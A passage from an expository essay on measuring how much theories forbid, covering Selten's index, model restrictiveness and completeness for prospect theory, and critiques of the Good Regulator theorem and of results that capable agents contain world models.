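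The two-week example requires no simulation. A random shopper buys between 0 and 6 apples in the first week, so she buys more than 4 with probability 1/3. The same holds for bananas in the second week. She therefore fails with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or about 11 percent. This probability depends on how much money she has in the second week.

| Second week's budget | Random shoppers who violate GARP |
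|---|---|
| $8 | 7.4% |
| $12 | 11.1% |
| $18 | 7.4% |
| $22 | 2.7% |
| $24 or more | 0% |

At these prices, no second-week budget makes random shoppers fail more often than $12 does. Adding weeks raises the failure rate, because one bad purchase of each kind is enough for a violation. If the two weeks' prices alternate for ten weeks, with a $12 budget each week, a random shopper fails with probability (1 − (2/3)⁵)², or about 75 percent.

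The economist Reinhard Selten (1991), in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, combined the results for real people and for possible behavior in one index,

*m* = *r* − *a*,

where *r* is the share of people whose behavior fits the theory and *a*, the area, is the share of all possible behavior that fits it. A theory that allows everything has *r* = *a* = 1 and scores 0. A theory that allows nothing has *r* = *a* = 0 and also scores 0. Popper's two extremes, the tautology and the self-contradiction, thus get the same score. A negative score means that people fit the theory less often than random choosers do.

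If 95 percent of real shoppers pass the two-week test, which 89 percent of random shoppers also pass, the theory scores only 0.06. If 80 percent of real shoppers pass the ten-week test, which 25 percent of random shoppers pass, the theory scores 0.55. The second result is much better for the theory, although a larger share of real shoppers violated it.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's index to household spending to find out whether a high pass rate is a success for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". They used a survey of Spanish consumers, which the working-paper version, Beatty and Crawford (2010), describes as large and nationally representative, with broad coverage of commodities. They concluded that correcting pass rates with the index can radically change how well the theory seems to perform.

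Boccardi objects that the measure ignores how a person's own choices affect the chance of detecting a violation. In the two-week example, a shopper who buys 2 apples and 8 bananas in the first week can't afford that basket in the second, when it costs $18, so she passes whatever she buys then. A shopper who starts with 5 apples and 2 bananas passes only if she buys more than 4 apples in the second week, so GARP rules out a third of her second budget line. The area is 89 percent for both shoppers, even though only the second could fail.

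### Theories that take up no volume

Selten's index doesn't work for theories that consist of a formula with a few adjustable numbers, or parameters. A leading example is cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people value gambles. Researchers often test it by asking for certainty equivalents. A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure amount that she would accept in its place. In one common version of the theory, a lottery that pays *x* with probability *p* and a smaller prize *y* otherwise has the certainty equivalent *c*, where

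*c*^α = *w*(*p*)*x*^α + (1 − *w*(*p*))*y*^α and *w*(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ).

The parameter α describes how quickly extra money loses value. The function *w* replaces the true probability with a decision weight; γ sets the function's curvature and δ sets its height. If γ = δ = 1, the weight equals the probability, and the theory reduces to expected utility.

With 25 lotteries, a full set of answers is a point in a 25-dimensional space. As the theory's three parameters vary, its predictions cover only a three-dimensional surface, which has zero volume in that space, just as a line drawn on paper has zero area. Einsiedler explains that a volume measure therefore rates every theory of this kind as maximally restrictive, regardless of how much behavior it can approximate. A line that zigzags densely across the paper comes close to every point on it but still has no area. The pass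 rate is also uninformative, because hardly anyone's 25 answers will lie exactly on the surface.

Exact fit can mislead even when the volume isn't zero. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2026), compare two models of a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. One requires the second number to be larger than the first. The other divides the square of possible pairs into a fine grid and allows only alternate cells. Each model covers half the square, so Selten's area is the same for both. But the grid model is barely restrictive, because every pair it forbids is very close to one it allows.

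Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure how far a theory is from data that someone has made up. First, the researcher decides which made-up data sets are eligible, for example by requiring that nobody value a lottery above its top prize. A computer then draws many eligible data sets at random, with equal probability, and finds the parameter values with which the theory fits each one best. The researcher also calculates the error of a naive baseline rule on the same data sets. Restrictiveness is the theory's average error divided by the baseline's average error,

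*r* = E[*d*(theory, *f*)] / E[*d*(baseline, *f*)],

where *f* is a random data set and *d* measures the distance between predictions and data. (This *r* is not Selten's pass rate.) As long as the baseline is a special case of the theory, the result lies between 0 and 1. A theory with restrictiveness 0 fits any eligible data perfectly. One with restrictiveness 1 fits random data no better than the naive rule does.

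A very restrictive theory can still be wrong, so the researchers also use real data to calculate its completeness, which is the share of the baseline's avoidable error that the theory removes. On 25 lotteries that 179 people in Zurich had valued, the mean squared error was 98.32 for the baseline, which predicts each lottery's expected payout, and 63.75 for prospect theory. The lowest possible error was 61.87, achieved by a lookup table that stores the average answer for each lottery. Prospect theory removed 34.57 of the 36.45 points that any rule could remove, so its completeness was 0.95. The lookup table has completeness 1 but restrictiveness 0, because its entries can take any values, so completeness alone can't show that a theory has content.

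### Lotteries and games

Fudenberg and colleagues compared prospect theory with disappointment aversion, a two-parameter theory in which people give extra weight to results worse than the lottery's certainty equivalent. In the random data sets, each lottery's value had to fall within its range of prizes, and a lottery with better prizes or better odds had to have a higher value.

They also studied how people play a game the first time they see it, using 466 games in which each player has three actions. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players at the lowest level choose at random, and those at each higher level respond as well as possible to a mixture of the levels below. A single parameter sets the proportion of players at each level. In the simpler "logit level-1" model, everyone responds imperfectly to a random opponent: they are more likely to choose actions with higher payoffs, but don't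 always choose the best one. A third model adds these imperfect responses to the full hierarchy. The baseline for all three models is the random policy.

| Theory | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.992 | 0.436 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.727 |
| Hierarchy with logit responses | 2 | 0.971 | 0.729 |

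Prospect theory leaves 5 percent of the baseline's avoidable error on real answers and still only 28 percent on random ones, so much of its success comes from its ability to fit almost anyone who prefers better lotteries to worse ones. Disappointment aversion leaves 73 percent on real answers and 47 percent on random ones. It therefore fits real answers worse than random ones, which corresponds to a negative score on Selten's index. The cognitive hierarchy model's predictions are far from perfect, but it can hardly fit random play at all, so flexibility doesn't explain what it gets right about people.

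The number of parameters in a theory poorly predicts its restrictiveness. Simplified versions of the two lottery theories, all with one to three parameters, range in restrictiveness from 0.28 to 0.92. The same formula also has more content in some settings than in others. Prospect theory is nearly empty only for simple lotteries, and its restrictiveness rises to 0.57 on a set of lotteries with three possible prizes and to 0.83 on a set with six.

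Restrictiveness can also show which parameter is useful. Adding γ, the curvature of the decision weights, to any simpler version of prospect theory improves the fit to real answers considerably while reducing restrictiveness only a little. Adding δ improves the fit only slightly and makes the theory much less restrictive. Both parameters make the formula more flexible, but people's answers vary mostly in the way that γ allows.

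### The parameter values that researchers expect

To measure restrictiveness, Fudenberg and colleagues fit a theory's parameters to each data set. But an economist who uses prospect theory has some idea of the parameter values from earlier experiments, and would be surprised by a population whose γ was close to zero. Einsiedler counts such expectations as part of the theory and represents them by a probability distribution over the parameters, based mainly on published estimates. She draws parameter values from this distribution instead of fitting them to the Zurich answers, and checks how well the resulting rules predict.

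Her measure of restrictiveness has two parts. The first, *u*, is again the distance between the formula and random data, but she divides it by the distance for the most extreme rule possible, so her numbers aren't comparable with those above. On her scale, a rule that always predicts the midpoint between the two prizes scores 0.25. The second part, *v*, measures how strongly the expected parameter values concentrate on a few of the formula's possible predictions. The combined restrictiveness is 1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*). For prospect theory, *u* is 0.140 and *v* is 0.949, which gives 0.956.

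| Theory | Restrictiveness, formula only | Restrictiveness with expected values | Completeness, fitted | Completeness with expected values | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.140 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 0.641 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.336 | 0.877 | 0.616 | 0.521 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.281 | 0.956 | 0.626 | 0.020 | 3% |

The formulas alone exclude little, but adding the expected parameter values excludes most of what remains. This makes a theory better only if the values are right. With these values, prospect theory keeps two thirds of its fitted completeness and expected utility keeps most of it. Disappointment aversion keeps almost none, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting it to the people whose choices it was supposed to predict. When Einsiedler instead drew parameters evenly from the ranges researchers consider admissible, all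 three theories did worse than the midpoint rule.

The expected parameter values for prospect theory come from a meta-analysis of 166 papers, one of which reported the Zurich experiment. Einsiedler considers the overlap small. A harder test used 25 lotteries in which the same people could only lose money. Prospect theory was 0.980 complete when fitted to their answers. With the parameter values that the literature suggests for losses, its completeness was −0.293, worse than the midpoint rule. Einsiedler attributes this failure mainly to the two largest lotteries, where people were more cautious than the formula allows at the usual parameter values. The expected values did add content to the theory, because they led to predictions that observation could contradict and, in this test, did contradict.

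One can also read the distribution of a theory's parameters as a claim about how people differ. A theory that forbids more is then not always better. Einsiedler calculates how far the actual spread of answers is from that of a population that gives every possible answer equally often, and gets 0.185 on a scale from 0 to 1. A theory can match the actual answers perfectly only if its own figure is also 0.185. Prospect theory comes close, at 0.166, with its best-fitting distribution. Expected utility, at 0.475, can't produce enough variety among people with any distribution of its parameter.

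### Which random chooser?

All these measures depend on how the random chooser is specified. In the two-week example, the random shopper was equally likely to pick any point on her budget line, and she failed 11 percent of the time. A shopper who picks at random from the middle third of each line never fails. One who tosses a coin to decide which fruit to spend all her money on fails a quarter of the time. All three spend half their money on apples on average. Someone could therefore make GARP look more demanding by choosing the coin tosser as the benchmark.

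In their 2020 draft, Fudenberg and colleagues compared choosing a distribution for the random data sets to choosing the alternatives in a statistical power calculation. Intuition and prior knowledge guide the choice, and no formal argument settles it. In the published paper, they defend equal probabilities more firmly. Once a researcher has decided which data sets are eligible, only one distribution makes them all equally likely, so there is less room to pick a convenient one. They also derive equal weights from a symmetry axiom, which says that it doesn't matter which of the eligible data sets a theory fits well. Anyone who rejects the axiom can weight the data sets by how plausible they seem.

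Whether a random chooser's answers are uniformly distributed depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose the chooser prices a lottery that pays 1 franc or 100 francs. Half the prices lie above 50.50 francs if they are uniform in francs, but half lie above 10 francs if their logarithms are uniform. Switching between the two scales only relabels the outcomes, yet it changes which behavior counts as typical of a random chooser.

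Small changes to the distribution matter little in the lottery example. When Fudenberg and colleagues tried 100 distributions close to the uniform one, prospect theory's restrictiveness stayed between 0.27 and 0.32. Dropping the requirement that better lotteries get higher values changed it only from 0.28 to 0.29. These checks don't cover random choosers of a very different kind.

Details of how restrictiveness is defined can change how models compare. The 2020 draft divided the theory's error by the baseline's for each of 100 random data sets, then averaged the ratios. The published version uses 1,000 data sets and divides the theory's average error by the baseline's. In the draft, logit level-1 was both more complete and more restrictive than the cognitive hierarchy model. In the published version it is less restrictive, so neither model is better on both measures. *Model Restrictiveness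 in Functional and Structural Settings*, a later extension by Fudenberg, Gao and You, finds that models look more restrictive when evaluated over a continuous range of situations than over a finite set. It also describes the choice of distance measure as a substantive modeling decision.

Completeness also depends on which naive rule a theory is compared with. Disappointment aversion has a completeness of 0.27 in one paper and 0.626 in the other, for the same 25 lotteries. In Einsiedler's calculations, the theory's mean squared error is 88.64 and the lookup table's is 61.70. The midpoint rule's error is 133.69, so the theory removes 45.05 of the 71.99 points of avoidable error, or 63 percent. If the naive rule is instead to predict the expected payout, its error is 98.19, and the theory, with the same predictions, removes 9.55 of 36.49 points, or 26 percent.

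Beating a random chooser also doesn't rule out simpler explanations. A machine that always spends half its money on apples and half on bananas never violates GARP, because its purchases maximize the number of apples multiplied by the number of bananas. In the ten-week test, a thousand such machines would give utility maximization a Selten score of 0.75, well above the 0.55 from the human shoppers in the example.

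## The claim that every good regulator is a model of what it regulates

A regulator keeps some quantity steady against disturbances, as a heating system does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, presented a theorem that, in their view, meant anyone designing a regulator must build a model of the system to be regulated. They added that a brain must model its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. People still cite the theorem for the claim in the paper's title. For example, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites it for the condition that a decision-maker needs a good model of the environment it manipulates.

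### Success as low entropy

Conant and Ashby start from a natural definition of success. Some of the possible outcomes are good, and a regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcome among the good ones. A hunter succeeds, for instance, if the shot hits the pheasant whatever the bird's angle and the wind. But they then replace this definition with another, which measures how varied the outcomes are by their entropy,

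*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and about 1.58 bits if three outcomes are equally likely. A regulator is successful, on this definition, if it makes *H*(*Z*) as low as possible. Conant and Ashby chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can only classify, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

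The proof involves three quantities. *S* is the state of the system, including any disturbance, *R* is the regulator's response, and *Z* is the outcome, which depends only on *R* and *S*. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a climate control unit can heat a room, stay idle or cool it. The table gives the resulting temperature in degrees Celsius.

| Weather (*S*) | Heat | Stay idle | Cool |
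|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Mild | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Hot | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The only temperature possible in all three kinds of weather is 20 degrees, so the only way to reach zero entropy is to heat when it is cold, stay idle when it is mild and cool when it is hot. Someone who saw only this regulator's responses could work out the weather. Replacing the unit with a rock has the same effect as always staying idle, which gives 15, 20 and 25 degrees equally often and an entropy of 1.58 bits. A random policy does worse, at about 2.20 bits.

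### The proof

The main step is a lemma that under an optimal regulator, each state leads to only one outcome. Suppose the unit responds correctly to cold and mild weather but tosses a coin in hot weather to decide whether to cool or stay idle. The room is at 20 degrees with probability 5/6 and at 25 with probability 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the unit cools three times in four in hot weather, the probabilities become 11/12 and 1/12, and the entropy falls to 0.41 bits. If it always cools in hot weather, the entropy is zero.

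The same adjustment works for any regulator that randomizes between two outcomes in some state. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal.

An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as unnecessary complexity. If the regulator always uses one of those responses instead, the entropy is unchanged and the response becomes a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*). They call such a regulator a model of the system. The theorem therefore covers only the simplest optimal regulators, although the title refers to every good regulator.

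### A model in name only

Conant and Ashby considered many meanings of "model", from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to several kinds of mathematical correspondence. They conceded that with so many available, it might seem possible to make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definition. The definition they adopted requires only that the regulator respond in the same way each time the system is in the same state.

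In the room example there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign one response to each kind of weather. Only one of them gives zero entropy, but all 27 are functions of the weather. A badly wired unit that cools the room in cold weather, stays idle in mild weather and heats the room in hot weather produces temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees. The weather can be inferred from its responses as fully as from the best regulator's. By Conant and Ashby's definition it is equally a model, so their conclusion rules out only randomizing and allows every deterministic regulator, however bad. The claim that every policy maximizes some strict utility function also rules out only randomizing.

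A function can also be constant. Suppose the task is to keep a wine cellar's temperature steady in the same weather.

| Weather (*S*) | Keep the door shut | Open the door | Run the fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Mild | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| Hot | 12 | 28 | 19 |

Keeping the door shut gives 12 degrees in all weather, and no other policy reduces the temperature's entropy to zero. A rock leaning against the door keeps it shut. The rock's response is a constant function of the weather, so the rock is a simplest optimal regulator and therefore a model of the weather, even though nobody could learn anything about the weather by looking at it.

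In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) called the original paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He noted that a regulator that only copies its input to its output could count as a model of an arbitrarily complex system. He added that in the proof the regulator can respond to the system's state directly, so it never has to infer that state from indirect evidence.

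This last assumption is a problem for an ordinary thermostat, which measures the temperature of the room, not the weather outside. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation, and they acknowledge that it can't bring the entropy to zero, because the temperature has to drift before the thermostat reacts. They contrast it with a cow in a stream of icy air, whose nervous system senses the cold at the skin and raises heat production before the blood cools. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) argues more broadly that the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

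### Reliably bad outcomes

Entropy depends only on probabilities, so swapping the probabilities of a good outcome and a bad one does not change it. If a heating system holds a bedroom at exactly 60°C in all weather, the temperature has zero entropy. By Conant and Ashby's measure, that system is better than one that lets the temperature vary between 19°C and 21°C.

In the comments under Wentworth's post, one reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clear it succeeds on some days and fails on others, while one that does nothing gets garbage every day. Doing nothing produces lower entropy, so it counts as good regulation. Another commenter replied that "good" here means only good at keeping things regular. Wentworth replied that a designer can choose which variable's entropy to minimize. If that variable includes extra coin tosses whenever the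 result is bad, worse results mean more entropy. This works, but the designer has built the goal into the choice of variable.

A condition that excludes the rock is that no fixed response succeeds. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, show what follows from it in a simple task. A fair coin toss sets a challenge, a sensor records it, the record determines an action, and the action produces a response that has to match the challenge. Any fixed response is right only half the time. If the regulator errs with probability ε, below one half, each of the three links must carry at least

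1 − *h*₂(ε) bits, where *h*₂(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

A regulator that is wrong one time in ten needs each link to carry at least 0.53 bits of information. A rock carries none, so it can't perform this well.

The amount of information doesn't distinguish good regulators from bad ones. LuValle and colleagues compared two noisy controllers that were identical except that one inverted its action. Both carried the same amount of information in every link, but one succeeded 78.8 percent of the time and the other 21.2 percent.

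### A memory that must serve several goals

Wentworth's repair adds a delay. The regulator receives some information early and stores part of it. Later it learns which task it has to perform and responds using only its memory and the later information. He assumes that the regulator maximizes expected utility and stores as little as it can without performing worse.

Suppose the early information is a morning weather report of frost, ice, cloud or sun. Frost and ice both mean the day is certain to be cold, cloud means it will be mild, and sun means it will be hot. In the afternoon the regulator learns whether it must keep the room at 20 degrees or the cellar at 12. If its memory doesn't distinguish cloud from sun, it can't choose correctly between staying idle and cooling the room. Neither task depends on whether the report was frost or ice, so the smallest sufficient memory groups them together.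 There are 15 ways to group the four reports, and an optimal regulator with minimal memory can use only one.

If the regulator were given the task in the morning, it could store only the response. For the cellar that response is always the same, so the regulator would need no memory, and a rock could do the job. A regulator that only had to lower the blinds on hot days would not need to store whether a day was cold or mild. When the task is unknown, the memory has to preserve every distinction that any task might require.

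Reports are usually less certain than these. Wentworth therefore requires that whenever two reports imply different probabilities for the state of the system, the best response differs for at least one task in the set. For example, if one report implies a 60 percent chance of cold and another implies a 70 percent chance, heating might be worthwhile in one task only above 65 percent. He proves that, under these conditions, the memory separates two reports exactly when they imply different probabilities.

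The proof has two directions. If two reports imply the same probabilities, they pose the same problem in every task, so the same responses are best and a minimal memory doesn't distinguish the reports. If two reports imply different probabilities, the best responses to them differ in some task, so an optimal regulator has to distinguish them.

A rock has only one internal state, so it fails whenever two reports imply different probabilities. A lookup table can pass. It could file the four morning reports under the labels A, A, B and C, then look up a response for each label and task. Nobody could recover the chances of cold weather from these labels alone. One commenter objected to Wentworth's wording for a similar reason. Quite different systems can lead to the same optimal memory, so the memory encodes the probabilities only together with the regulator's responses.

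Other commenters questioned how often the conditions hold. One, who was hopeful about applying the result to neural networks, noted that training data may not be varied enough to make every difference in probability matter. A network would then store only what had affected its performance so far. Another observed that a regulator with only approximate knowledge of its environment should store more information than its expected tasks require, because it could otherwise fail on new ones.

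Wentworth's theorem also requires the regulator to be exactly optimal. A regulator that treats reports of a 60 and a 61 percent chance of cold as the same may lose almost nothing, but the theorem no longer applies to it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) says that earlier regulator results, as a group, rely on strong axioms, cover only specialized, exactly optimal cases, or do not prove that a representation is necessary. Later theorems, including those of Richens and colleagues, allow agents to fall somewhat short of the optimum.

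### Beliefs that an observer attributes

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues drop the requirements of optimality and simplicity and change what it means to have a model. Their agent has an internal state *x*, which determines its action, and the environment has a state *y*. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the agent moves to a new internal state that depends on its old one and the reading. This setup is deterministic, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend their result to systems with randomness, so the result doesn't cover the random policy.

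An observer chooses a good set, the pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as acceptable. The set can express a goal about the environment, such as a room temperature, or about the agent, such as its body temperature. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

The observer describes the agent's beliefs with an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state *x* a set ψ(*x*) of environment states. When the agent is in state *x*, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(*x*). A careful reasoner with this belief would work out what each of those states becomes after the agent's action, then discard the resulting states that conflict with the new sensor reading. The set assigned to the agent's next internal state must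 contain every state that remains. It may also contain others, because Virgo and colleagues allow the agent to forget.

For example, suppose a thermostat controls a heater, and the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reads "low" at 19 degrees or below, "middle" at 20 and "high" at 21 or above. The thermostat turns the heater off after "high", turns it on after "low" and leaves it unchanged after "middle". The good set contains all pairs with temperatures from 19 to 21. The pairs (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 20) and (off, 21) form a regulating set, since each leads to another of the four.

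| Heater | Attributed belief | New reading | Temperatures that fit | Heater next | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | middle | 20 | on | 19 or 20 |
| On | 19 or 20 | high | 21 | off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | middle | 20 | off | 20 or 21 |
| Off | 20 or 21 | low | 19 | on | 19 or 20 |

In every row, the new belief includes the temperature that fits the reading, so the beliefs update consistently. In the rows with a "middle" reading, the new belief also loses information, because a perfect reasoner would know that the temperature was exactly 20.

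The beliefs in the table come directly from the regulating set, and the general proof works the same way. Let ψ(*x*) contain every *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in the regulating set. The agent and environment never leave that set, so if *y* is in ψ(*x*), the next environment state is in ψ of the next internal state. This is the condition for consistent updating. The regulating set lies within the good set, so whatever the agent believes possible is acceptable. The regulating set isn't empty, so at least one internal state has a non-empty belief. Each step also holds in reverse. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its actual environment, according to which its goal is always met.

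The two descriptions are equivalent, so attributing the beliefs to the agent rules out nothing that calling it a good regulator didn't already rule out. A thermostat with a broken heater can't keep a cooling room between 19 and 21 degrees, so it has no suitable beliefs either. The content of the claim therefore depends on the good set. If the observer declares every pair acceptable, the set of all pairs is a regulating set, and anything has a model. A cold room could refute the claim if the observer had fixed the good set in advance.

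### The doorstop and the detective

Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem to a doorstop that holds a door open. The doorstop has one internal state, so the observer can assign it only one belief: that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set, for example that the door is open and nobody is pushing hard enough to move it. If that is true now, it will be true at the next step, so the observer can consistently assign the same belief at every step. The set may be very complicated, but the belief never narrows down where in the set the environment is.

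They contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. Suppose there are four suspects, and the detective crosses off a name only for a sound alibi and accuses someone only when one name is left. The goal is to never accuse an innocent person. The regulating set can then consist of all the pairs in which the culprit's name is still on the detective's list, and the attributed belief is that the culprit is on the list. This belief narrows from four names to one as the alibis come in, and the detective's success depends on these changes.

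Virgo and colleagues' theorem allows trivial models, so it can cover systems that seemed to be counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behavior in simulations and robots, have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Conant and Ashby's successors often needed strong assumptions, which limited the systems their results covered. Virgo and colleagues include all good regulators in their deterministic setting, so the question is how each regulator's beliefs depend on its internal state. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice to designers, since a doorstop has a model in their sense but can be made without first building a model of the room.

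They leave open how to measure whether a model is trivial, and say only that the detective is more "intertwined" with the environment than the doorstop is. One possible measure is the number of different beliefs, which would be one for the doorstop, two for the thermostat and at least four for the detective. But suppose someone tapes a clock to the doorstop, and a church clock outside keeps the same time. If an observer chooses the regulating set in which the door is open and the two clocks agree, the doorstop has a different belief for every position of its clock's hands, although the clock does nothing to hold the door open. If the observer instead allows the clocks to disagree, the doorstop's belief never changes.

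Virgo and colleagues accept that the beliefs attributed to a system depend on the observer's choices. But they don't consider those choices arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. Their work arose partly from an attempt to understand a version of the free-energy principle, though they don't know whether the two are precisely related.

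### Switching the regulator off

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, adds a comparison with what happens when the regulator is off. He treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* as computer programs that interact and produce a record, such as a list of temperatures. The complexity *K* of a record is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. *R* is a good regulator if the record is simpler with *R* on than with it off, which means that the gap

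Δ = *K*(record with *R* off) − *K*(record with *R* on)

is positive. This excludes something that Conant and Ashby allowed. If the city's streets fill with garbage anyway, a regulator that does nothing has a gap of zero and gets no credit. Nor does a doorstop in a room where the door would have stayed open without it. A regulator that reliably produces a terrible outcome can still qualify, though, since a terrible record can be very simple.

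Ruffini counts *R* as containing a model of *W* if the two programs share information, so that knowing one shortens the description of the other. The number of bits saved is *M* = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*, *R*), up to a small correction. He assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance and proves that, given the record *x* with the regulator on,

*P*(*W*, *R* | *x*) ≤ *C* · 2^(*M* − Δ),

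where *C* is a constant. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap halves this upper limit. From this he concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

The rock at the cellar door is a counterexample to this reading. Suppose "off" means an open door, and the cellar's temperature then follows an irregular weather record with a complexity of 10,000 bits. With the rock in place, the temperature is always 12 degrees, so the gap is nearly 10,000 bits. If a program for the rock takes 100 bits, it can share at most about 100 bits with the weather. The inequality gives this pair of programs a tiny probability, mainly because any particular irregular record is improbable. But there are about 2^10,000 such records, and the rock would keep the cellar at 12 degrees under any of them. A limit on the probability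 of each pair therefore doesn't make it unlikely that one of these pairs is the true one.

There is also no general method for calculating the complexity *K*, so Ruffini suggests estimating it by the length of a compressed file. With a fixed compression program, an experimenter can measure the gap for a real device and might find that it is zero or negative. The claim that a device regulates in this sense is therefore testable, even if it doesn't follow that the device contains a substantial model.

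The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s, does specify what a regulator must contain. It applies to a narrower class of systems, linear ones, whose responses are proportional to their inputs. If a controller exactly cancels every disturbance of some class in the long run, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. For constant disturbances, such as a steady draft, the copy is an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. A simple on/off thermostat has no integrator, and Ruffini notes that the temperature it controls keeps cycling instead of settling at the set value.

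## The claim that capable agents contain world models

Under some definitions in the regulator theorems, even a doorstop has a model of its room. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more strictly, as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with a known limit on its error. These are the chances that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The paper proves that if an agent succeeds often enough at a wide enough range of goals, an observer can approximate these probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

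### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The transition probabilities are fixed and depend only on the current state and action. Every state can be reached from every other, so the theorem doesn't cover a building where a robot can fall down a shaft and never get out.

Goals consist of conditions on states and actions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several conditions in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or allow alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

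The agent is a deterministic policy that receives a goal along with the history. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best policy achieves the goal)

for every goal of depth *n* or less. For example, if the best policy repairs a machine 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must repair it at least 60 percent of the time.

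The theorem says that an observer can then calculate an estimate *p̂* of any transition probability *p* such that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *p* is 0.7 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.0145 at depth 2,001. Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best policy has an error of at most 0.046 at depth 2,001. The limit is less informative for rare outcomes. If *p* is 0.001, the error at depth 21 can be 0.01, ten times *p*.

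### Ten pushes at a door

Suppose a door sticks, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. A robot can achieve its assigned goal in two ways. It can step left and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or step right and then have it open more than *k* times in ten pushes. It closes the door after each opening and has no time limit. The robot can't affect how often a push works, so its first step is a bet on whether the door will open more than *k* times.

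| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | right |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | right |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | left |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | left |

The algorithm of Richens and colleagues presents these goals with *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when the robot first steps left. A perfect robot first steps left at *k* = 7. The algorithm then subtracts one half and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. The proof of the general error limit uses 7/10, which happens to be exactly right here. But a perfect robot would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741, so ten pushes can't narrow the probability further.

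An imperfect robot may choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of winning is at least 1 − δ times the better bet's. At *k* = 7 the worse bet is 62 percent as likely to win as the better one, so any robot with δ below 0.38 still switches at 7. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be from 0.55 to 0.75.

Each push adds two conditions to the goal, because the agent must make the push and get the required result. Ten pushes and the first step therefore give the goal a depth of 21. The observer needs only these ten goals to estimate this one probability, although the theorem assumes the agent is competent at every goal up to that depth. To recover the whole model, the observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

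An agent that pursues only immediate goals, which must hold right after its first action, reveals much less. Suppose the robot can push or pull, has the goal that the door be open at the next step, and pushes. Pushing is optimal whether both actions work nine times in ten or both work one time in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal for immediate goals put no limit on any single transition probability. The choices have to reflect which action is best, but not how good it is. In this example, pulling can't be more likely to work than pushing.

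### Recovering a model that was already there

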